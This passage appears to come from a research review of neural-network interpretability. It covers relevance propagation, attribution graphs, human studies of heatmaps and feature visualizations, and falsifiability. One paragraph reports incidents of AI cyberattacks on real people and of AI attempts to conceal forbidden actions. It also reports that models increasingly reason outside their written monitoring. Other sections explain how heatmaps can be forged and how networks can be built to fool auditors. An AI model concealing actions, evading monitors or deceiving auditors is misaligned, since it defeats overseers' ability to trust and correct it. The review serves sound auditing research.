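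That is the most favourable case, and the gains were smaller for the outputs of attention layers. This may be partly because RelP, following Ali and colleagues, treats attention weights as constants, while activation patching lets them change. A correlation also ignores scale, so it would be 1 even if every estimate were twice the true value. RelP therefore looks reliable for ranking components, and a researcher can check the highest-ranked ones by direct intervention.

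The second experiment looked for the sparse autoencoder features that make a verb agree with its subject in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The sets of features found with RelP preserved the behaviour about as well as those found with integrated gradients, which needed ten steps for each estimate. Around 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 individual neurons were needed to account for half. But the autoencoders do not reconstruct the activations perfectly, and the leftover error, which no feature describes, contained much of what the model needed. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed that error from the main stream of activations between layers.

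### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) takes the same idea further with Anthropic's attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows the intermediate steps that a heatmap's word scores leave out, as a network of readable features with arrows from each feature to those it influenced.

The feed-forward blocks are the main obstacle, because their neurons often have several meanings. The researchers therefore train a substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it describes activations with a few active features, but it learns to reproduce the output of the feed-forward blocks rather than its own input. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

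They then adapt the substitute model to a single prompt in two ways. They fix the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation steps at the values they had in the original model. They also add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's, so that the final scores match exactly. With everything else fixed, one feature affects the next only through weighted sums. The strength of an arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

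$$a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up the effects along every direct route between the two, including routes through attention heads. The arrows into a feature, together with its bias, add up to the sum it receives.

In a well-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used Texas as an intermediate step, which a heatmap over the words could not have shown.

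The calculation has a lot in common with LRP. Ali and colleagues had proposed fixing the attention weights and the divisors three years earlier, and LRP's basic rule also uses activation times weight to divide relevance. The two methods use these products differently. Suppose the "Texas" feature has an activation of 2, made up of 3 from "Dallas" and −1 from another feature. The graph records arrows of 3 and −1. If "Texas" has a relevance of 4 for the answer, LRP passes 6 to "Dallas" and −2 to the other feature, and continues down to the words, adding up the relevance that arrives at each place. LRP's numbers are shares of the final score, whereas those on the arrows describe one step. Concept relevance propagation, which traced the bee-eater's label back to a branch, lies between the two, but it uses the network's own channels and does not need a substitute.

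The method's main weakness is its reliance on the substitute. For an 18-layer test model, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original only about half the time without corrections. The corrections make the substitute's scores match the original's but have no readable meaning, so any influence that passes through them remains unexplained. The transcoder could also reach the right output by a different route from the original model. Experiments like the one with California check for this, but only for the features they change.

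Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. When the important step in a task is choosing which earlier word to copy, the graph omits most of the interesting part. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Even in those cases, the published diagrams are simplified and cover only part of what the model did.

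### The change of priorities

The two best-known industrial teams in this field have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, 2026. That team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but it now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

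One reason was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to obtain. Another was urgency. Companies monitor their models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write out before they answer, and Lindsey reports that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. There have also been incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and attempts to conceal forbidden actions. Investigators need to establish what drove a particular decision. LRP was designed to answer a similar question, but the answer has to come in a form that people can act on.

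The tools that Lindsey considers most promising translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, though Lindsey does not think they are reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published by the company Goodfire in November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues argue that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward blocks are easier to understand than most researchers had assumed. They find that these neurons are sparse, predictable, and possible to describe concisely. If this holds up, a decomposition could use the model's own neurons instead of a substitute that matches the model only half the time.

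LRP has become easier to use on unfamiliar designs. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies it to the record of elementary operations that a deep learning library keeps for computing gradients, so the program follows multiplications and additions instead of whole layers. If an operation cannot yet divide its relevance, the program stores the calculation and completes it later. *HiLRP* found that older versions of LRP failed on modern image networks. The new method addresses that problem, but someone still has to choose the rule for each kind of operation.

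LRP is also used in newer tools. Anthropic's Jacobian lens shows which concepts a language model represents in its middle layers. It averages derivatives over many positions in many texts, and the derivatives at some positions are very noisy. A variant called the R-lens uses LRP in the backward passes instead of the plain gradient. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, adopted this change in their J++ lens, which also filters out the noisiest groups of activations. In their tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, though they consider the result preliminary.

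## Do the pictures help people, and can they mislead them?

A heatmap or a computed image is useful only if it teaches the viewer something true about the network. To test this, researchers show people the pictures and ask them to predict what the network will do. For example, someone who knows what a neuron detects should be able to say which of two new photographs will activate it more.

### Predicting what excites a neuron

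In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked participants to choose which of two new photographs would excite a given channel of GoogLeNet. Participants first saw nine images that strongly excited the channel and nine that excited it least. These reference images were either photographs or images computed with the technique from *Feature Visualization*. In some trials, participants saw no reference images.

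The first experiment had only ten participants. They chose correctly 82 percent of the time with computed images and 92 percent with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment, with 23 people, gave the same result and found no significant difference between experts and lay people. With a single reference image instead of nine, the scores fell to 65 percent for computed images and 73 percent for photographs.

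Computed images helped, but ordinary photographs helped more. The comparison somewhat favours photographs, because the two images participants chose between were also photographs. A participant could match one dog with another without knowing whether the channel responds to the eye, the fur or the whole head. Computed images are meant to separate these possibilities, but this task hardly requires that.

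*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could predict how covering part of a photograph would change a channel's activation. The researchers took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. In one copy the patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the channel more. A person who knows that the channel responds to a dog's eye can predict that covering the eye will lower the activation more than covering the grass. The researchers recruited 323 people online, and two of the researchers also took the test as experts.

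| Reference images | Online participants | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Computed images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Some of each | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Computed images had no advantage even here. Every kind of reference image raised the online participants' scores by about seven points compared with no images. The blurred photographs, which showed directly which part mattered, helped no more than the others. Even the people who designed the test never scored above 73 percent, so much of the difficulty may lie in the channels themselves, which often have no simple meaning for a picture to convey.

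Wichmann, Brendel and Klein (2023) used a different task, asking participants to match five sets of natural images to the neurons they belonged to. The paper's title, *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, states its conclusion.

All these experiments used older techniques for computing images, and newer techniques give clearer pictures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study of MACO, a technique that keeps the balance of coarse and fine detail the same as in a typical photograph. The 174 participants predicted a neuron's preference better with MACO's images than with those from the 2017 technique. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) computes an image whose activations are distributed like those of real photographs, and uses LRP to discount activations that do not matter to the chosen neuron. In a study of 58 people,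 participants rated these pictures as clearer than MACO's. CLIP, which was not used to make the pictures, recognised the intended class in 67 percent of VITAL's pictures for a ResNet-50, compared with 13 percent of MACO's and 69 percent of real photographs.

Neither study tested whether the new pictures help people more than photographs do. Ratings of clarity are also weaker evidence than correct predictions. An image fitted to photographs of dogs will look like a dog, but some of that likeness may come from the photographs rather than the neuron, a problem that image generators share.

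### Larger networks are no easier to understand

Image networks have improved greatly since GoogLeNet, but *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that scaling them up had not by itself made their neurons easier to understand. One reason to expect an improvement was that larger networks have more neurons, so fewer of them should need several meanings. The study used the task of choosing between two photographs, and collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people about 767 neurons and channels in nine networks. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of one million.

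People scored about 80 percent on every network when they had photographs as references. None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old by then, and the newest designs were slightly harder to interpret. Photographs again helped more than computed images for every network where the researchers tested both.

The 80 percent score overstates how well people understood the neurons, because the two photographs to choose between were the most and least exciting ones in the collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues made the choice slightly less extreme, using a photograph that excited the neuron more than 99 percent of the others did, scores fell steeply. With computed images they fell almost to chance. The neurons' activations tapered off smoothly, so there was no sign that these photographs excited them for a different reason. People had learned what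 a neuron responds to most strongly but could say little about what it responds to less strongly.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) later found a flaw in the task. They repeated it for two of the nine networks but replaced the most exciting reference images with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the neuron. Random guessing would have given a score of 50 percent, but participants scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, presumably by elimination. If the least exciting images all show corn, for example, the photograph without corn is probably the right answer. ResNet-50 had originally scored 83 percent and the transformer 80, but when these new scores are subtracted, ResNet-50 trails by three or four points.

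The researchers replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that rule out elimination. In one, participants saw a feature's computed image, nine photographs and their heatmaps, and then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to appear. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which should avoid most polysemantic neurons. The analysis covers 377 participants and six vision transformers. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the results were as follows:

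| Network | How it learned | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | from labels | 86.0 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | from labels | 80.3 |
| CLIP | from images and captions | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | from images alone | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | from images and captions | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | from images alone | 71.0 |

The four networks trained without labels are "foundation models", which developers use to build other systems. All four scored below the label-trained network of the same size. Participants felt most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score in the table. Features that responded to a small area of the picture were easier to understand than features spread over the whole picture, and this explained much of the difference between networks.

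The clicking task is partly circular because participants saw heatmaps made with the RISE method, and the researchers scored their clicks against another RISE heatmap. However, the networks stayed in broadly the same order when the researchers rescored the clicks with a different method. The researchers found no significant relation between a network's interpretability and its accuracy, but with only six networks they could easily have missed a moderate one.

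These experiments are slow and expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons and channels would cost about $25,000. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) limited its user study to two features, one for leafless branches and one for water, and the 21 participants still needed 25 minutes on average. The Tübingen group behind many of these studies has developed a program that estimates how well people would understand a neuron. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Mechanistic Interpretability*, the group now wants to use this program during training so that networks develop neurons people can understand.

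### Learning from heatmaps

For heatmaps, the corresponding question is whether they help someone predict a network's answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 people. Participants studied five photographs with the network's answer and a heatmap for each, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without heatmaps. They did this three times. Removing the heatmaps from the test was a sensible precaution, because a heatmap can give away the answer without explaining it. The measure of usefulness was

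$$\text{utility}=\frac{\text{accuracy after learning with heatmaps}}{\text{accuracy after learning without them}},$$

averaged over the three rounds. A value of 1 means that the heatmaps made no difference.

There were three situations. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass, and the participants needed to discover this. In the second, a network separated two families of leaves that lay people cannot tell apart. In the third, a network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and the aim was to understand its mistakes. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over no heatmap:

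| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (not based on the network) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Covering parts of the image | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Heatmaps clearly helped people find the background bias. People who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted 84 percent of the answers in the last round, compared with 63 percent for people who saw none. Heatmaps helped a little with the leaves and not at all with the foxes. The study did not include LRP, but gradient times input, which often equals LRP's basic rule, gave no significant benefit anywhere. This is little evidence about the mixed rules that most LRP users now prefer.

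Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed for the foxes because the highlighted areas looked alike in both species. As with the woodpecker's head, a heatmap can mark a fox's ears but cannot show what about them made the difference. With the huskies, by contrast, someone who sees that the snow is marked in red has learned nearly everything. This explanation is only a hypothesis, since it rests on a correlation over three tasks, but it fits the user study of concept relevance propagation, in which that method had an advantage over plain heatmaps. Unfaithful heatmaps are a less likely explanation, because the fox heatmaps did as well as the others on a standard deletion test. Across the methods, faithfulness had a weak and possibly negative relationship with usefulness.

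### Trusting a wrong answer

People also use heatmaps to decide whether to believe a network. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. They tested Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be interpretable. One of these, BagNet, adds up evidence from small regions of a picture. The other two compare parts of a picture with prototypes, which are patches from training photographs.

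In one task, participants saw a single answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was right. For bird species explained with Grad-CAM, they accepted 72.4 percent of the right answers and 67.2 percent of the wrong ones, so the explanations usually persuaded them even when the answer was wrong. In the other task, they saw explanations for four possible answers, with the names hidden, and chose the one they thought correct. They chose correctly 71.2 percent of the time when the network was right but only 26.4 percent when it was wrong, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

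This second result shows that these heatmaps are a poor way to detect the network's mistakes. It doesn't show that they were unfaithful, because a heatmap explains why the network scored an answer highly, and a network can find strong evidence for the wrong bird. Even after performing badly with explanations, participants said they would give them up only for a network that was more accurate by an average of 6.2 percentage points in low-risk uses and 10.9 in high-risk ones.

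Part of the difficulty was reading the pictures. BagNet chooses the answer whose heatmap contains the most evidence, so participants could identify its answer by finding the reddest of four heatmaps. They succeeded about half the time when BagNet was right and 30 percent of the time when it was wrong. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE relies on fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which are unreliable, and that it hides activation values that prototype networks use to make predictions. These criticisms of the prototype results are fair, but they affect the Grad-CAM results much less.

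### How to forge a heatmap

Nobody had manipulated the pictures in these experiments. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone with access to a network can obtain almost any heatmap by altering a photograph too slightly for people to notice. In one example, the heatmap reads "this explanation was manipulated". The network's answer and its other outputs stay practically the same.

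The program searches for an altered image $\mathbf{x}'$ that makes the following sum small:

$$\|h(\mathbf{x}')-h^{t}\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(\mathbf{x}')-g(\mathbf{x})\|^2.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the original photograph, $h(\mathbf{x}')$ is the heatmap of the altered one, $h^t$ is the heatmap the forger wants, and $g$ gives the network's outputs. The first term moves the heatmap towards the target, the second keeps the outputs near their original values, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. After a few thousand small steps, a photograph of a dog had the heatmap of a photograph of a cat. This worked for all six methods tested, with 100 photographs each, including LRP using the alpha=1 rule with the pixel rule in the bottom layer.

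A network with two inputs shows how so small a change can do so much. Let

$$f=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

which, for positive inputs, is simply the larger of the two. At the input (1.01, 1) the score is 1.01, and the basic rule gives $x_1$ a relevance of 1.01 and $x_2$ zero. At (1, 1.01) the score is still 1.01, but now $x_2$ gets all the relevance and $x_1$ gets none. Each input changed by about one percent, the score did not change, and the explanation reversed.

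Dombrowski and colleagues explain this by curvature. All inputs with the same score form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. In the example, the contour for a score of 1.01 is a right-angled corner, and the two inputs lie on either side of it. Moving the input a short distance around the corner turns the gradient by 90 degrees. ReLU networks have many such corners, and a photograph with thousands of pixels gives the forger an enormous number of directions in which to change it.

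Their defence is to round off the corners. When computing the heatmap, the program replaces ReLU by the softplus function,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right).$$

With a large $\beta$ this is almost the same as ReLU, and with a small one the bend is gradual. In the example, $\beta=1$ changes the gradient at (1.01, 1) from (1, 0) to about (0.502, 0.498). At (1, 1.01) it is about (0.498, 0.502), so the two explanations now nearly agree. For softplus networks in general, and for gradients scaled to length 1, the researchers prove that

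$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d\le\beta\,C\,d,$$

where $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby inputs with the same score, $d$ is the distance between them along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in the area, and $C$ depends on the weights. Halving $\beta$ halves the largest possible change.

The proof covers only the gradient, but in experiments smoothing also recovered the original heatmaps for the other methods, including LRP. A forger who knows about the smoothing can try to manipulate the smoothed heatmap instead, but with much less success. The defence takes only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad, which has a similar effect, needs 10 to 50. The drawback is that the heatmap explains a smoothed version of the network. In the example, it gives both inputs about half the credit even though the real network used only the larger one.

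A picture of a dog won't produce a cat's heatmap by accident, because forging one takes thousands of deliberate steps. But the corners that make forgery possible are there even when nobody exploits them, and Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which small changes to a picture altered its heatmap in no particular pattern. A doctor comparing the heatmaps of two nearly identical scans should therefore check that a difference survives smoothing before reading much into it.

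### Networks that hide what their neurons do

A company that wants to conceal a bias from an auditor controls the network as well as the photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks that work normally but produce false pictures under activation maximisation. Their first method exploits the fact that the search for an image starts from noise and passes through pictures unlike any photograph. They trained a small classifier to recognise such pictures, which it did with 99.49 percent accuracy, and wired it into the network. With $E=1$ for a photograph and $E=0$ for a computed picture, the circuit amounts to

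$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big)+\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE).$$

$F$ is the neuron's true activation, $D$ is a decoy's activation, and $k$ is a large number. With $F=3$, $D=5$ and $k=100$, a photograph gives $A=3$, the true value, and a computed picture gives $A=5$, the decoy's value. An auditor who computes an image for $A$ therefore sees whatever the builder designed the decoy to respond to most strongly, which in one case was the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

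The second method needs no classifier. Computed images activate neurons far more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added a component that switches on only when activation exceeds the highest value they had seen for natural images. The pictures for all 512 channels in one layer of a ResNet-50 then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

These tricks require a dishonest builder, but the researchers found signs of the same problem in ordinary networks. They compared how GoogLeNet processes photographs of a class, such as crocodiles, with how it processes the computed image for that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, photographs of crocodiles produced activations no more similar to those for the computed crocodile than photographs of flowers or pizza did. The similarity increased only in the last third. Some of this difference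 is expected, because early layers respond to fine texture, where computed images look least natural. But the network still processes the two kinds of image partly differently before it classifies both as crocodiles, so the computed image is a doubtful guide to how it handles a real crocodile.

Ordinary networks also contain silent neurons, which do not respond to any photograph in the ImageNet training set. In three ResNets, they made up between 2.3 and 4.4 percent of all neurons. In ResNet-50, 156 whole channels were silent. Activation maximisation still produces pictures for these channels, and they look just like the pictures for working channels. Someone could write a convincing description of what a silent channel detects, although it contributes nothing to the classification of any training photograph.

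Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the pictures are generally not enough to predict a neuron's response to other inputs, however carefully people interpret them. At best, activation maximisation finds the inputs where a neuron's activation is highest and lowest, together with those two values. Suppose a neuron has one input between 0 and 1, and its activation is 0 at one end and 1 at the other. The activation might rise almost to 1 at once and stay there, or stay near 0 until the very end. The pictures are the same in both cases, but at an input of 0.5 the activation is close to 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the second. The safest guess is one half, which anyone could make without seeing the pictures. The same limit applies to neural networks in general, and even to functions that can only rise. Among the kinds of function they considered, exact prediction is possible only for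 constant functions and for straight lines with a single input.

The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, and Borowski's participants scored 82 percent, so real neurons are more predictable than the worst case. But that score was for the photographs that activated the neurons most and least. With computed images, people's accuracy fell almost to chance when the photographs were slightly less extreme. The theorem gives a reason to expect this drop, since knowing a neuron's extremes places so little restriction on its responses between them.

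### A neuroscientist looks at a microprocessor

Computing or collecting the images that activate a neuron most strongly is a method borrowed from brain research, as is deleting neurons. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked whether such methods work on a system that people already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and the Atari game console. They treated its 3,510 transistors as neurons and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours. Because they simulated the chip, they could record every transistor at every moment, far more than anyone can record from a brain.

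Researchers removed one transistor at a time from a chip and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game. Such a transistor performs some simple operation, such as part of an addition, that only that game happens to need at the start, but a neuroscientist might call it the "Donkey Kong transistor".

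Other standard methods did little better. The activity of some transistors followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as a cell in the visual cortex follows light, but this did not show what the transistors did. A statistical analysis of all the activity picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, which the researchers recognised because they already knew to look for them. More data would not have helped, because they already had all of it. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods find real structure in the data but do not show how the chip processes information.

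Their result is a warning about particular inferences, and it does not rule out the analogy. A chip differs from a network in some important ways, since engineers designed it around exact logical operations, and three games are a very small sample of behaviours. But the warning applies directly to experiments that delete parts of a network. Without separate evidence of what each channel detected, Bau and colleagues might have called the channels that mattered for recognising ski resorts "ski resort neurons".

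### Claims that could turn out false

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos argued that the field relies too much on intuition and that this had already produced illusory progress, most clearly in heatmaps and studies of single neurons. A picture that makes sense to us feels like an explanation, so we stop looking for evidence against it. Geirhos and colleagues quote their advice: "One's skepticism should be proportional to the feeling of intuitiveness". Leavitt and Morcos still wanted researchers to use intuition, but as a source of hypotheses, each stated so that an experiment could refute it.

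To be testable, the claim "This channel detects dogs' eyes" needs to predict something more specific than that pictures of dogs will activate the channel, such as that covering the eye will lower the activation more than covering the nose. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in 2021. The description of curve detectors in *Zoom In* passed a harder test, when neurons built by hand from it behaved like the originals. Heatmap methods can be tested by randomising the network's weights, and a method fails if its heatmaps barely change.

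Some researchers reply that AI has so far borrowed only the simplest of neuroscience's methods. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* notes that the usual ways of visualising networks derive from classical recordings of single cells, and that the more sophisticated technique of reverse correlation is not yet widely used in machine learning. In the basic version of this technique, an experimenter shows a cell many random patterns and averages those that came just before it fired. This uses the cell's ordinary responses as well as its strongest ones, so it could address the weakness that the harder prediction tasks exposed. However, a simple average will miss much of what a strongly non-linear neuron does.

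*'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* uses experiments that physiologists had designed for V4, an area in the middle of the visual pathway, to study an artificial network. Some of the network's neurons responded to the curvature of an object's outline much as V4 cells do. The experimenters could also show the network far more photographs than they could show a monkey, and these revealed that two of the neurons preferred something like a dog's paw and a wolf's pointed ear, respectively. The paper therefore raises the question of whether V4 cells that seem to encode curvature are also selective for the texture or colour of particular objects. This is the kind of correction Leavitt and Morcos were asking for, because a wider set of images cast doubt on a neat description based on a few simple shapes.

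Pictures of single neurons also leave out what neuroscientists call the projective field, which depends on a neuron's outgoing connections, as its receptive field depends on its incoming ones. Geirhos and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which Lehky and Sejnowski examined artificial neurons that looked like edge detectors. They found from the outgoing connections that these neurons were helping to determine whether a shaded surface curved outwards or inwards. LRP takes outgoing connections into account, but activation maximisation and network dissection ignore them, which is why a silent neuron can have a convincing picture.
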